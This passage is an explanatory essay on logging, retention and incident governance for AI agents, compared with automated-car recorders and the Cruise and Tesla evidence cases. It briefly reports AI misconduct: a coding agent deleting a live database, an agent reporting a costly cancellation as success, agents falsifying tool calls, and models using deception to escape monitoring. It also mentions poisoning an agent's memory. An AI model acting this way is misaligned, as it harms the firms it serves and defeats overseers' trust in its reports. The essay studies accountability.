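Teams of agents multiply these volumes, and agents that work through a screen add screenshots. The table assumes one 500-kilobyte screenshot per step.

| Record | Size |
|---|---|
| Driving-mode recorder, six months | 50 KB |
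| One agent, one task, additions only | 1.6 MB |
| The same task with screenshots | 102 MB |
| The same task, text only, full input saved at every step | 161 MB |
| 1,000 agents, one task each, additions only | 1.6 GB |
| 1,000 agents with screenshots | 102 GB |
| 1,000 agents, text only, full input saved at every step | 161 GB |
| Test vehicle, raw camera images, one hour | 5.2 TB |

Agents in a team also read each other's messages. If each of 1,000 agents posts ten messages of 500 tokens and every agent reads them all, the messages take up 20 megabytes. Storing a separate copy in every agent's log would take 20 gigabytes. Storing a 32-byte reference to each message instead would take 320 megabytes, plus the 20 megabytes for the originals. Files can take up even more space. An agent that edits a 50-megabyte spreadsheet 20 times produces a gigabyte of versions unless the software saves only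 the changes.

The amount of data stored can vary widely between tasks. Yu and colleagues examined a system that prepares supply-chain quotations. Half of its tasks left less than 715 kilobytes, but one left 131 megabytes, even though its finished documents took up only 2.6 megabytes. A designer who planned for the typical task would badly underestimate the total storage needed.

Yu and colleagues consider the obligations that come with keeping data a greater concern than the cost of disks. That cost is indeed small, at least for text. A firm whose agents complete 10,000 tasks a day, at 1.6 megabytes each, accumulates 23 terabytes in four years, which fits on a few hard disks, so cost is not a good reason to delete these logs early. Saving the full input at every step would take 2.3 petabytes, and the cost would then matter.

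### Why a crash sensor works so well

A designer can keep a short record all the time, save a full record only after a trigger, or do both. UN Regulation 185 requires both for automated cars. Chapman recommends that slow automated vehicles use both crashes and signs of danger, such as a short time to collision, as triggers.

A crash is an unusually convenient trigger for saving data. The car already needs a sensor for its airbags that measures sudden changes of speed, and these seldom have a harmless cause. The sensor reacts at the moment of the harm, and much of what an investigator needs to know happened in the few seconds before. Crashes are also rare, so a recorder can save them in detail.

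Agents have no equivalent. The booking system reported the Leipzig cancellation as a success, and the loss of €310 appeared only as text in a normal tool result. The deletion at PocketOS also succeeded technically. Even for cars, where software can measure speeds and distances, UN negotiators needed several drafts of a near-miss trigger. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI has no widely adopted system for recording near misses, and lists as an open question when a single AI incident begins and ends.

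Several events could serve as triggers, but each would miss important cases:

| Trigger | Would catch | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible action | The PocketOS deletion, if the recorder recognised the command | A biased ranking of job applicants |
| Denied permission | An agent looking for a way around a rule | The PocketOS deletion, because the token allowed it |
| Alert from a monitor | A payment above a set limit | Harm that nobody had told the monitor to look for |
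| Complaint | The Leipzig loss, once the firm noticed it | Harm to people who never learn that an agent was involved |

Irreversible actions can be hard to recognise. Cancelling booking 4471 lost the firm its money. The command to cancel booking 4498, which would have cost nothing, differed only in the booking number. To tell them apart, the recorder would have had to interpret the refund terms more accurately than the agent did. Many irreversible actions are also routine. Nobody can unsend an email, so an office agent could set off this trigger all day.

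Denied permissions are much easier to detect, because the software that refuses the action can save the record at the same time. Most refusals will have ordinary causes, such as an expired password, but each unneeded record takes up only a few megabytes.

Automated monitors miss many incidents even in ordinary operations. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. These were service failures, but harm done by agents may be even harder to detect automatically because the software appears to work normally.

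Complaints are the most direct evidence that somebody has suffered harm, though Chapman warns that reports from passengers and other road users can be subjective and biased. Complaints also come last, so they can trigger the saving of a full record only if the firm keeps the full text of every task for a while.

A trigger can also fire in time but save the wrong run. Suppose that in March an attacker plants a false bank account number in an agent's memory, and in June the agent pays an invoice into that account. The payment triggers a full record of the June run. If the firm deletes untriggered runs after a month, it will have deleted the March run, which contained the attacker's text. To prevent this, the firm would have to link every entry in the agent's memory to the run that created it, and keep that run for as long as the agent could still use the entry.

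Harm spread over many decisions may not set off any trigger. Chan and colleagues mention recording only samples of an agent's behaviour, and a random sample would help detect such harm. If an employer kept the full logs of 800 randomly chosen applications, half from women and half from men, it could measure the difference between their rejection rates to within about seven percentage points. That would reveal a severe bias but not a slight one, and it would be little help to an applicant whose log was not in the sample.

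The firm with 10,000 tasks a day could combine these methods in layers. The figures assume 25 kilobytes for a list of the main events in a task, and triggers in 2 per cent of tasks:

| Layer | Kept for | Size |
|---|---|---|
| List of main events, every task | Four years | 0.4 TB |
| Full text, every task | Six months | 2.9 TB |
| Full text, tasks with a trigger | Four years | 0.5 TB |

The total is less than a sixth of what four years of full text would need. More importantly, most of the private content disappears after six months. But if someone discovers harm after that, in a task without a trigger, only the list remains.

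### Two rules of six months

Section 63a requires the data to be deleted after six months, or after three years if the vehicle was in an accident, whereas the AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months.

The German rule covers data on where a person was and when, which nobody needs after most journeys. In *Ein Treuhandmodell für Autodaten?*, Hoeren reads the six-month limit as a minimum too, so that nobody may delete the data earlier. The three-year limit only roughly matches the limitation period for civil claims, which normally starts at the end of the year in which the claim arose and the injured person learned of it. After an accident in January, the record can therefore be deleted most of a year before the claim expires.

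The AI Act requires companies to keep logs for a minimum period, so that some history exists if a fault becomes visible only after months of use. The upper limit comes mainly from data protection law, which lets companies keep personal data only for as long as they need it for their purpose.

The difference matters little when harm comes to light quickly:

| Harm found after | Car under section 63a | High-risk agent under the AI Act |
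|---|---|---|
| One week | The record exists | The log exists |
| Eight months | The record exists only if the car was in an accident | The log exists if the company kept it longer than the minimum |
| Four years | The record should be gone | The log probably no longer exists |

If a hiring agent rejects an applicant who asks for the reason a week later, the employer can look it up in the log. If the applicant learns only after eight months that an agent made the decision, the employer may already have deleted the log. However, the Act also requires a retention period appropriate to the system's purpose, which for hiring could well be longer than six months. If an audit after four years finds that the agent rejected women more often than men, the individual logs will still exist only if the employer had a lawful reason to keep them.

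For cars, the retention rules are weakest eight months after a journey without an accident. A driver who is still contesting a speeding fine from that journey has no record to show that the system was driving, unless someone obtained a copy in time. After four years, the loss of records matters less for compensation because most claims have expired. However, engineers who discover that an old software version issued its takeover requests too late can no longer check individual journeys.

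Germany's longer period works because an accident is usually obvious. A similar rule for agents would also need an event to start the longer period, but the hiring agent's unfair rejections look the same as its fair ones. A fixed maximum of six months would therefore be riskier for agents than for cars.

Deletion can also be difficult in practice. The German motoring club ADAC argues in *Datenspeicher nach § 63 a StVG* that deleting the data inside the car when the retention period ends, or when the owner sells the car, is hardly practical. Deletion is easier to automate on a server, but the deployer, the model company and several tool providers may all hold copies of an agent's log. Yu and colleagues note that when logs share a single stored copy of a text, the software may remove that copy only when no remaining log refers to it, and that deleting only the reference leaves the text on the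 disk.

### The case for deletion

A driving-mode record reveals where a person was at a few moments, whereas an agent's log can contain that person's letters, medical appointments and bank details, along with messages from people who never chose to use the agent. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents take over much of what people do, information about the agents will amount to information about their users. This information will also be easier to collect than information about human activity, because it passes through the companies that run the agents. Governments or those companies could misuse it for surveillance.

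Removing names protects people only partly. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data stripped of identifying details. Deletion is the only safeguard that still works after someone has broken into the server.

But deleting logs quickly, even for the sake of privacy, also destroys evidence, which can suit a company that has something to hide. Deletion also has little effect on how well the company's agents work. When Yu and colleagues switched off saving in five frameworks, the agents did their tasks about as well as before.

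### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

This conflict came before a US court in a lawsuit The New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 for using its articles to train AI models. The newspaper and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how the system used their work. OpenAI was deleting some of those logs, often because users had asked it to.

In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything, but asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted to delete. By May, OpenAI had still not said whether it would preserve those chats without an order. *Order* (2025), dated 13 May, required the company to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete and store them separately, even where a user's request or a privacy law required deletion.

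OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the preservation order covered the free version of ChatGPT, several paid versions and the interface businesses use to build their own products, including agents. It did not affect the versions for large organisations and universities, or business customers whose contracts ruled out storage, leaving nothing to preserve.

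OpenAI called the demand an overreach that broke its promises to users. But the judges had a serious reason for it, because if people who used ChatGPT to copy articles were more likely to delete their chats, the remaining logs would understate the copying. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that District Judge Sidney Stein accepted this as a "permissible inference" when he refused to lift the order in June. The order also preserved the deleted chats of a vast number of people who had nothing to do with the dispute.

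The two sides eventually agreed to narrow the duty. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended the general duty to preserve logs as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to about 90 websites that the publishers had named.

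In January 2026 a judge ruled that OpenAI must hand over 20 million anonymised logs (Berg, 2026, *OpenAI Told To Produce 20M ChatGPT Logs In Copyright Case*). In March Judge Wang ordered it to produce another 88 million from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected texts (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*). In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting logs and for concealing that it had tools to search them (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI called the allegations false and said it was defending its users' privacy (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*). In early November the parties were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright questions (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US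 government included, against New York Times*).

### Stopping deletion after an incident

A company could do something similar to the narrower agreement from the start if its software could suspend deletion for selected records, which is known as a preservation hold. The lawyers Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion by user, region or product. EU data protection law can permit such a pause, because a company may refuse a deletion request if it needs the data for a legal claim.

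Suppose a hiring agent rejects an applicant on 4 January, the employer deletes logs after six months, and the applicant alleges discrimination on 3 June. The employer has a month to act. The hold would have to cover:

- the log of the rejection, with the agent's instructions and the versions of the model and tools;
- the logs for the other applicants for the same job, because a claim of discrimination depends on comparison;
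- earlier runs that supplied anything in the agent's memory;
- any copy at the company that runs the model.

The second item affects people who have not complained and may not want the employer to keep their applications. The employer could limit the intrusion by replacing the applicants' names with codes and storing the logs separately. The fourth item may already be lost. If the model came from OpenAI under its standard terms, OpenAI would have removed the inputs and outputs from its logs in early February.

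The software then marks these records, and every shared piece of text they refer to, so that automatic deletion skips them. It also needs to record who ordered the hold, when and why, and set a date for reviewing it. Once the dispute is over, the ordinary retention period applies again, and the software deletes anything overdue.

A hold without a stated purpose and an end date can turn into general storage. A German bill of 2026 would let authorities order the preservation of future telecommunications data about who contacted whom and when. There is already a recommendation to the Bundesrat, published by the Deutscher Bundestag, to extend this power to the states' intelligence services.

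A hold cannot recover deleted records. If the applicant had complained on 5 July, a day after the deletion date, the employer could have preserved only the list of main events. The employer also has to place the hold, even though the complaint is about its own agent, and an outsider would struggle to notice if the employer left out an unfavorable log.

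## Who should hold the records, and who may read them?

In the hiring example, the employer has to preserve the logs that could prove its own agent wrong. Cars create the same conflict of interest. Section 63a entitles authorities and claimants to the driving-mode data, but it does not settle who keeps the data before they request it. Germans have argued over whether to store it in the car, on the manufacturer's servers, or with a data trustee, an independent body that releases records only to those entitled to them.

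### The German dispute over a trustee

Insurers want a trustee to hold the records. According to Hoeren, a representative of the insurer Allianz told a traffic law conference in Goslar in January 2018 that a trustee should manage all the data from cars and provide them cheaply and on equal terms to insurers and anyone else with consent or a legal right. The conference's working group instead recommended storing only the section 63a data, both in the car and with an independent third party, and making the keeper alone responsible for providing them.

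ADAC's *Fahrmodusspeicher für automatisierte Fahrfunktionen* (2019) also calls for two copies. A second copy makes manipulation harder and is still available after the owner sells the car or a crash destroys it. The motoring club wants drivers accused of an offence to have a simple way to clear themselves. If the only record were in the car, they might have to pay an expert or a garage to read it. A trustee could produce anonymised statistics on how often cars crash in automated mode.

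In its *Stellungnahme zur Ausgestaltung des Fahrmodusspeichers nach § 63a StVG* (2021), the German road safety council (Deutscher Verkehrssicherheitsrat, DVR) recommends moving each record to a neutral store as soon as possible, then deleting it from the car no later than when the keeper changes. A seller cannot simply reset the memory, because the law forbids early deletion. The DVR also insists that the trustee holding the records have no commercial interest in the data and no possible liability for the crash. This would exclude the manufacturer and the keeper, and probably the insurers too.

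Germany's vehicle testing organisations also want a neutral body. The TÜV association proposed a "TrustCenter" to manage access rights, according to the background to a parliamentary question answered by the federal government (Bundesregierung, 2020). Neutral trustees would store the data needed for official purposes such as vehicle inspections. Bönninger (2021), who heads a central body for vehicle inspection, goes further in *Stellungnahme zur 111. Sitzung*, and wants a sample of driverless vehicles to send data continuously to a neutral organisation with state authority. That organisation could notice when a system's performance declined, without waiting for a crash. But testing organisations earn money from inspections, so they might fail the DVR's test themselves.

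Several manufacturers preferred a concept called NEVADA, in which other companies obtain data through an interface on the manufacturers' side. In the Bundesregierung's *Transparenz und Sicherheit bei Kraftfahrzeugen mit hoch- oder vollautomatisierter Fahrfunktion* (2019), members of parliament questioning the government suggested that manufacturers want first access because it helps them improve their technology and protects their reputation after a crash.

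Data protection advocates want the data to stay in the car, where the keeper has physical control of them. This avoids a central collection of records of people's journeys, but it leaves the evidence with someone who may have a reason to destroy it.

Hoeren considers the keeper unsuited to the task section 63a assigns, because in 2018 keepers usually neither controlled the data nor had a right to demand it from the manufacturer. Other legal scholars Hoeren cites point out that keepers would also have to check whether a claimant was entitled to the data, and could be liable if they released it wrongly.

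Hoeren also doubts that a trustee could work, because an automated car produces too much data too quickly. This is a good objection to Allianz's demand for all the data, but a weak one if the trustee holds only the driving-mode record, which takes up about 50 kilobytes in six months. Hoeren's question about how to fund a trustee is harder to answer, because a trustee needs its own income to be independent of both carmakers and insurers. If it charged for each request, insurers could become its main customers.

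The government did not choose between these positions. In 2020 it was still waiting for the UN rules and said that access for accident experts might require a new law. The UN rules left the question to national law, and Germany still has no ordinance creating a trustee.

### What the EU Data Act changes

Since September 2025 the EU Data Act has given keepers much of the right that Hoeren found missing. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, users of connected products, including keepers and people who lease cars, can demand the data their use generates and can have it sent to someone else, such as an insurer or a garage. The company that holds the data, usually the manufacturer, must give it to the user free of charge and in a machine-readable format.

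The right covers raw and pre-processed data but not the manufacturer's own analyses. Companies may restrict access in narrow circumstances, for example to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity. Lawyers disagree about whether the Data Act covers data that can be read only through the diagnostic socket. An injured cyclist cannot normally use the Act directly, because access depends on the car's user, and so still has to rely on the keeper's duty under section 63a.

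EU rules treat the event data recorder differently. It has been compulsory in new passenger cars since July 2024. Its data stay in the car, and third parties generally need the keeper's consent to read them, although authorities can order a read-out after a serious accident.

The Data Act does not create a trustee either. It gives the keeper a right to ask the manufacturer for data, but if the manufacturer says the data do not exist, the keeper may have no way to check.

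### Cruise and the missing part of the report

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by the robotaxi company Cruise. The Cruise car ran over the woman and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet (6 metres).

Cruise had a video that showed the dragging. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, employees gave the regulator NHTSA a summary by video call the morning after the crash that did not mention it. They tried to play the video, but technical difficulties kept the relevant part from playing. That afternoon Cruise submitted a written report that also left out the dragging, although the report had to describe events before, during and after the crash. Cruise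 sent NHTSA the video the same day, but did not correct the written account in a further report ten days after the crash.

Cruise admitted providing a false record to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, cooperate with investigators and report annually to prosecutors on a new safety compliance programme. Prosecutors can still bring the charge if Cruise breaks the agreement during its three-year term. NHTSA had already fined the company $1.5 million for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report after last year’s pedestrian* (2024). California's public utilities commission fined it another $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. The state also revoked Cruise's permit.

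The record was complete, and NHTSA had a copy within a day, but the company's description of it was false by omission. A regulator can discover such an omission only if it also receives the recording and examines it. For an AI agent, that could mean reading hundreds of pages of log to check a one-page report.

### The crash data Tesla could not find

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the company failed to find its own copy of the evidence. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the assistance system Autopilot switched on. He bent down to pick up a dropped phone, and the car went through a junction at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

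After a crash, a Tesla normally compiles its data into a package called a snapshot and sends it to the company. Tesla can turn a snapshot into a video of what the car's systems were detecting and doing. The plaintiffs, Benavides Leon's family and Angulo, began asking for this data in May 2023. Tesla replied that it had never received the complete snapshot.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes what happened next. Tesla said it had searched for two identifiers, one for the car's computer and one for the journey, and found neither. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot and discovered that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash and that Tesla had held it ever since.

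According to a Washington Post report quoted in FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling*, a hacker known as greentheonly took only minutes to find the key data, which were marked for deletion. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of trying to destroy evidence and of steering the police away from it. In April 2025 Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence of this but concluded that Tesla had been negligent. She ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of obtaining and analysing the data, but refused to punish it by deciding the case against it.

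This ruling is easy to confuse with an October 2025 order in a separate Florida case, under state court rules. In that order, quoted by CleanTechnica (2025), the court found that Tesla had "willfully" disregarded orders to produce documents.

The plaintiffs said data Tesla had withheld would help prove that the car's radar had detected the parked vehicle from more than 350 feet (107 metres) away, which at 62 mph is nearly four seconds before impact. A record of the driving mode could not have shown whether the radar detected the vehicle.

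In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent (Marquette University Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeal court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which also supports Tesla's appeal, lists the case as pending (*Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026).

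The case supports ADAC's argument for two copies, because the plaintiffs had to read the copy in the car to prove that Tesla had the snapshot. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the vehicle safety expert Philip Koopman advises people in a serious Tesla crash to make sure nobody touches the computer and to document who has handled it. A firm that rents an AI agent may have no such second copy, because the model runs on another company's servers.

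### Three ways to obtain a record

Under Section 63a, data is released on request. NHTSA's crash reporting rule requires companies to report without being asked. In aviation, independent investigators collect the evidence themselves.

| Model | Who starts it | Purpose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release on request | Police or a claimant | Settle one case | The person asking must know that a record exists |
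| Mandatory reporting | The company | Find dangerous products | The company writes the account |
| Independent investigation | A public investigator | Prevent a repeat | Expensive, so it suits only a few cases |

Under an international convention on civil aviation, the sole objective of an accident investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame or liability. Investigators take charge of the flight recorders, and the rules restrict other uses of cockpit voice recordings. This makes it easier for pilots and companies to speak openly. In the United States, a claimant cannot use the NTSB's accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, although courts can consider the underlying facts.

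Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for a similar system for self-driving vehicles, with inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risks, without establishing blame. They can enter premises, take evidence and require people to provide information. The Act also makes it an offence for companies to withhold safety information or give false safety information, which addresses the kind of omission in the Cruise case.

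An independent investigator may still depend on the company. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB relied on Uber to play back the system's classifications. But outsiders find an independent finding more convincing than the manufacturer's own statement, even when the finding helps the manufacturer. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports the NTSB's finding that the driver of a Tesla that crashed into a Texas family's home had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

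### Who holds an agent's record?

A car's data are in at most a few places, such as its own computers and the manufacturer's servers. With an agent, several companies may each have one part of the record, and the user may have another. In the Leipzig case, where an agent cancelled the wrong hotel booking, the parts might be spread like this:

| Holder | What it may have | What it probably lacks |
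|---|---|---|
| The clerk | The instruction, the screen and the account settings | What the agent did in the background |
| The firm using the agent | Permissions, approvals and the scaffolding's log | The model's full reasoning |
| The model company | Inputs, outputs, full reasoning and the model itself | What the booking site did afterwards |
| The booking site | Requests received, refund terms and the state of each booking | The clerk's instruction |

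Ezell and colleagues suggest asking users for details that only users have, such as the permissions they granted. They also acknowledge that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings. If a customer's contract rules out storage, the model company's part of the record may not exist.

A holder could therefore answer a request for "the log" honestly but incompletely. An investigator needs to ask each holder for its part and use a shared identifier to combine the parts. Tesla's failed search shows how much finding a record can depend on an identifier, even within one company.

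### What AI incident laws require

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. Sidhu and colleagues list the deadlines: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious incidents, including serious harm to health, property or the environment and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, but before informing the authorities it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later examination of the causes.

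Article 73 requires only a report, but Article 21 lets the authorities demand automatically generated logs that are under the provider's control. Deployers must also cooperate with the authorities. The Act does not give an injured person the same access. Someone affected by certain high-risk decisions, such as a rejected job applicant, can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but that explanation, like Cruise's report, comes from the organisation whose conduct is in question.

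A court may be able to obtain more. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets a court order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The directive protects individuals, so it would not help the firm in the Leipzig case recover its €310.

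US state laws cover much rarer events. California's SB 53 applies to developers of the most powerful models, known as frontier models. According to Sidhu and colleagues, they must report:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, if this results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to escape its developer's controls or monitoring, if this greatly increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

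The developer has 15 days to inform California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The required report is short and does not have to include an activity log. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same definition of an incident.

None of these rules would have required a report on the PocketOS case, in which a coding agent deleted a company's live database. The agent was not a high-risk system under the AI Act, and nobody was hurt. If a hiring agent systematically rejected women, the incident could be reportable in the EU but would not meet the California definition.

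No organization appears to have a standing power to investigate serious incidents with AI agents in general, as the NTSB can investigate transport accidents. The EU's AI Office can demand information from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate those models, and national authorities supervise high-risk systems. By contrast, METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face depended on the access OpenAI gave it.

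### Open problems in incident governance

A July 2026 paper by Sidhu and colleagues compares how laws, public databases and companies define, classify, monitor, report and analyse AI incidents. Its main finding is that there are no standard requirements for monitoring and reporting. No company can see every sign of harm, because the signs are spread across model developers, cloud providers and the businesses that build on their products.

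The definitions differ most over near misses. The AI Act's covers only harm that has happened, while California's also covers some deception by a model before it causes harm. Some researchers want companies to report every incident and near miss. That would reveal patterns across cases that look harmless individually, but it could overwhelm the authorities if people had to read each report.

The forms also call for different information. The European Commission's draft template initially calls for a description of what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the definitive cause to a later report. A framework from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, includes an early question about whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor. Even an apparently simple field can be ambiguous. An incident's "end date" could be the day the company fixed the system or the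 day the harm stopped.

Sidhu and colleagues propose a template that links first, follow-up and final reports through a common number. Reporters would mark dates and some other details as known, estimated or unknown. This could have made it easier for Cruise to correct its first report, but would not have forced it to. The template has fields for what the system did and which factors may have contributed, but none for the log itself.

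They also reviewed the public safety policies of 11 AI developers. About half described a dedicated process for responding to and investigating incidents. This is evidence of what the companies promise in public, which may not reflect everything they do internally. Sidhu and colleagues' guidelines for monitoring include controlling who can read a log, recording each access and storing the log so that unauthorised changes can be detected.

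### How a tamper-evident log works

A hash chain is a common way to make changes to records detectable. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and even a small change gives a completely different one. With a modern hash function, finding a second text with the same fingerprint is practically impossible.

In a hash chain, the software calculates each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint together. With three entries from the Leipzig log and invented four-character fingerprints, the chain might look like this:

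| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search bookings for "Leipzig" | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | Cancel no. 4471 | 7c1e | a93f |
| 3 | No. 4471 cancelled, €310 not refunded | a93f | 05d2 |

If somebody later changes entry 2 to "Cancel no. 4498", its fingerprint becomes 41b8, which no longer matches the a93f stored in entry 3. Anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch. Removing entry 2 also breaks the chain, because entry 3 then refers to a fingerprint that no remaining entry produces.

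A company that controls the whole log can get around this by recalculating every fingerprint from the changed entry onward. The forged chain is consistent, but it ends in a different fingerprint, such as c6e0. Somebody outside the company can detect the forgery only if they received the original final fingerprint, 05d2, before the change. That outside copy also shows whether the company has cut off the end of the log. Without entry 3, the first two entries still form a valid chain, but it ends in a93f instead of 05d2.

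A trustee could therefore protect a log without reading it. Real fingerprints are often 32 bytes long. At that length, a firm whose agents complete 10,000 tasks a day would send the trustee 320 kilobytes of final fingerprints a day, or about 117 megabytes a year. This would largely overcome Hoeren's objection about data volume. The firm would still have to keep the log itself, because nobody can reconstruct the text from a fingerprint.

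The chain cannot prove that the log was complete or true when the software wrote it. If the agent asked the clerk for approval and the recorder never saved the request, the fingerprints will still match. If an agent falsifies a tool call, as some agents did in the transcripts METR examined, the chain preserves the false entry. It also does not protect the log until the first fingerprint reaches an outsider.

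An investigator can find some of these omissions by comparing logs from different companies. For example, the booking site's log may show a cancellation that is missing from the agent's log. This works only for actions that leave a record elsewhere, and a request for approval that appeared only on the clerk's screen may not leave one.

### Trade secrets, privacy and self-incrimination

Logs can reveal trade secrets, so developers may object to sharing them. A system prompt may contain months of work, and competitors could use a model's full reasoning to train their own. But investigators can read logs without publishing them. The AI Act requires authorities to keep confidential information secret, and courts can limit who sees the evidence. According to Taylor Wessing, under the Data Act companies should provide filtered data or secure access where possible instead of refusing altogether.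 However, outsiders cannot check conclusions that rest on material they are not allowed to see, such as most of the reasoning METR read at OpenAI.

Privacy is a more serious objection, because the people whose messages appear in a log may have nothing to do with the incident. A trustee that stored full logs would also attract hackers. If the trustee held only fingerprints, the private text could stay with the deployer until somebody had a right to see it. The deployer should add a random value to each entry before calculating its fingerprint. Otherwise an outsider could guess a short entry, such as a booking number, by trying every possibility. Investigators should also receive only the parts they need, as section 63a requires for cars. But Sidhu and colleagues warn that collecting less personal data can make it harder to trace what happened.

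The third objection is that nobody should have to help prove their own guilt. A driver who is also the keeper might have to release a record showing that they ignored a takeover request. The protection against self-incrimination mainly covers statements that the state forces a person to make, and it is weaker for records that already exist. Companies also have less protection than individuals. In the United States, a company cannot invoke the constitutional right against self-incrimination to withhold its records.

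People may still record or report less if they expect punishment for it. One remedy is to protect the report but not the log. Similarly, under German data protection law, prosecutors may use a company's mandatory notification of a data breach against it only with its consent. Such a rule for AI incidents would let a firm explain its mistake without prosecutors using the explanation against it unless it consented, while the log remained available as evidence. The rule should not protect false reports, since Cruise's offence was the omission in its report, not the crash.
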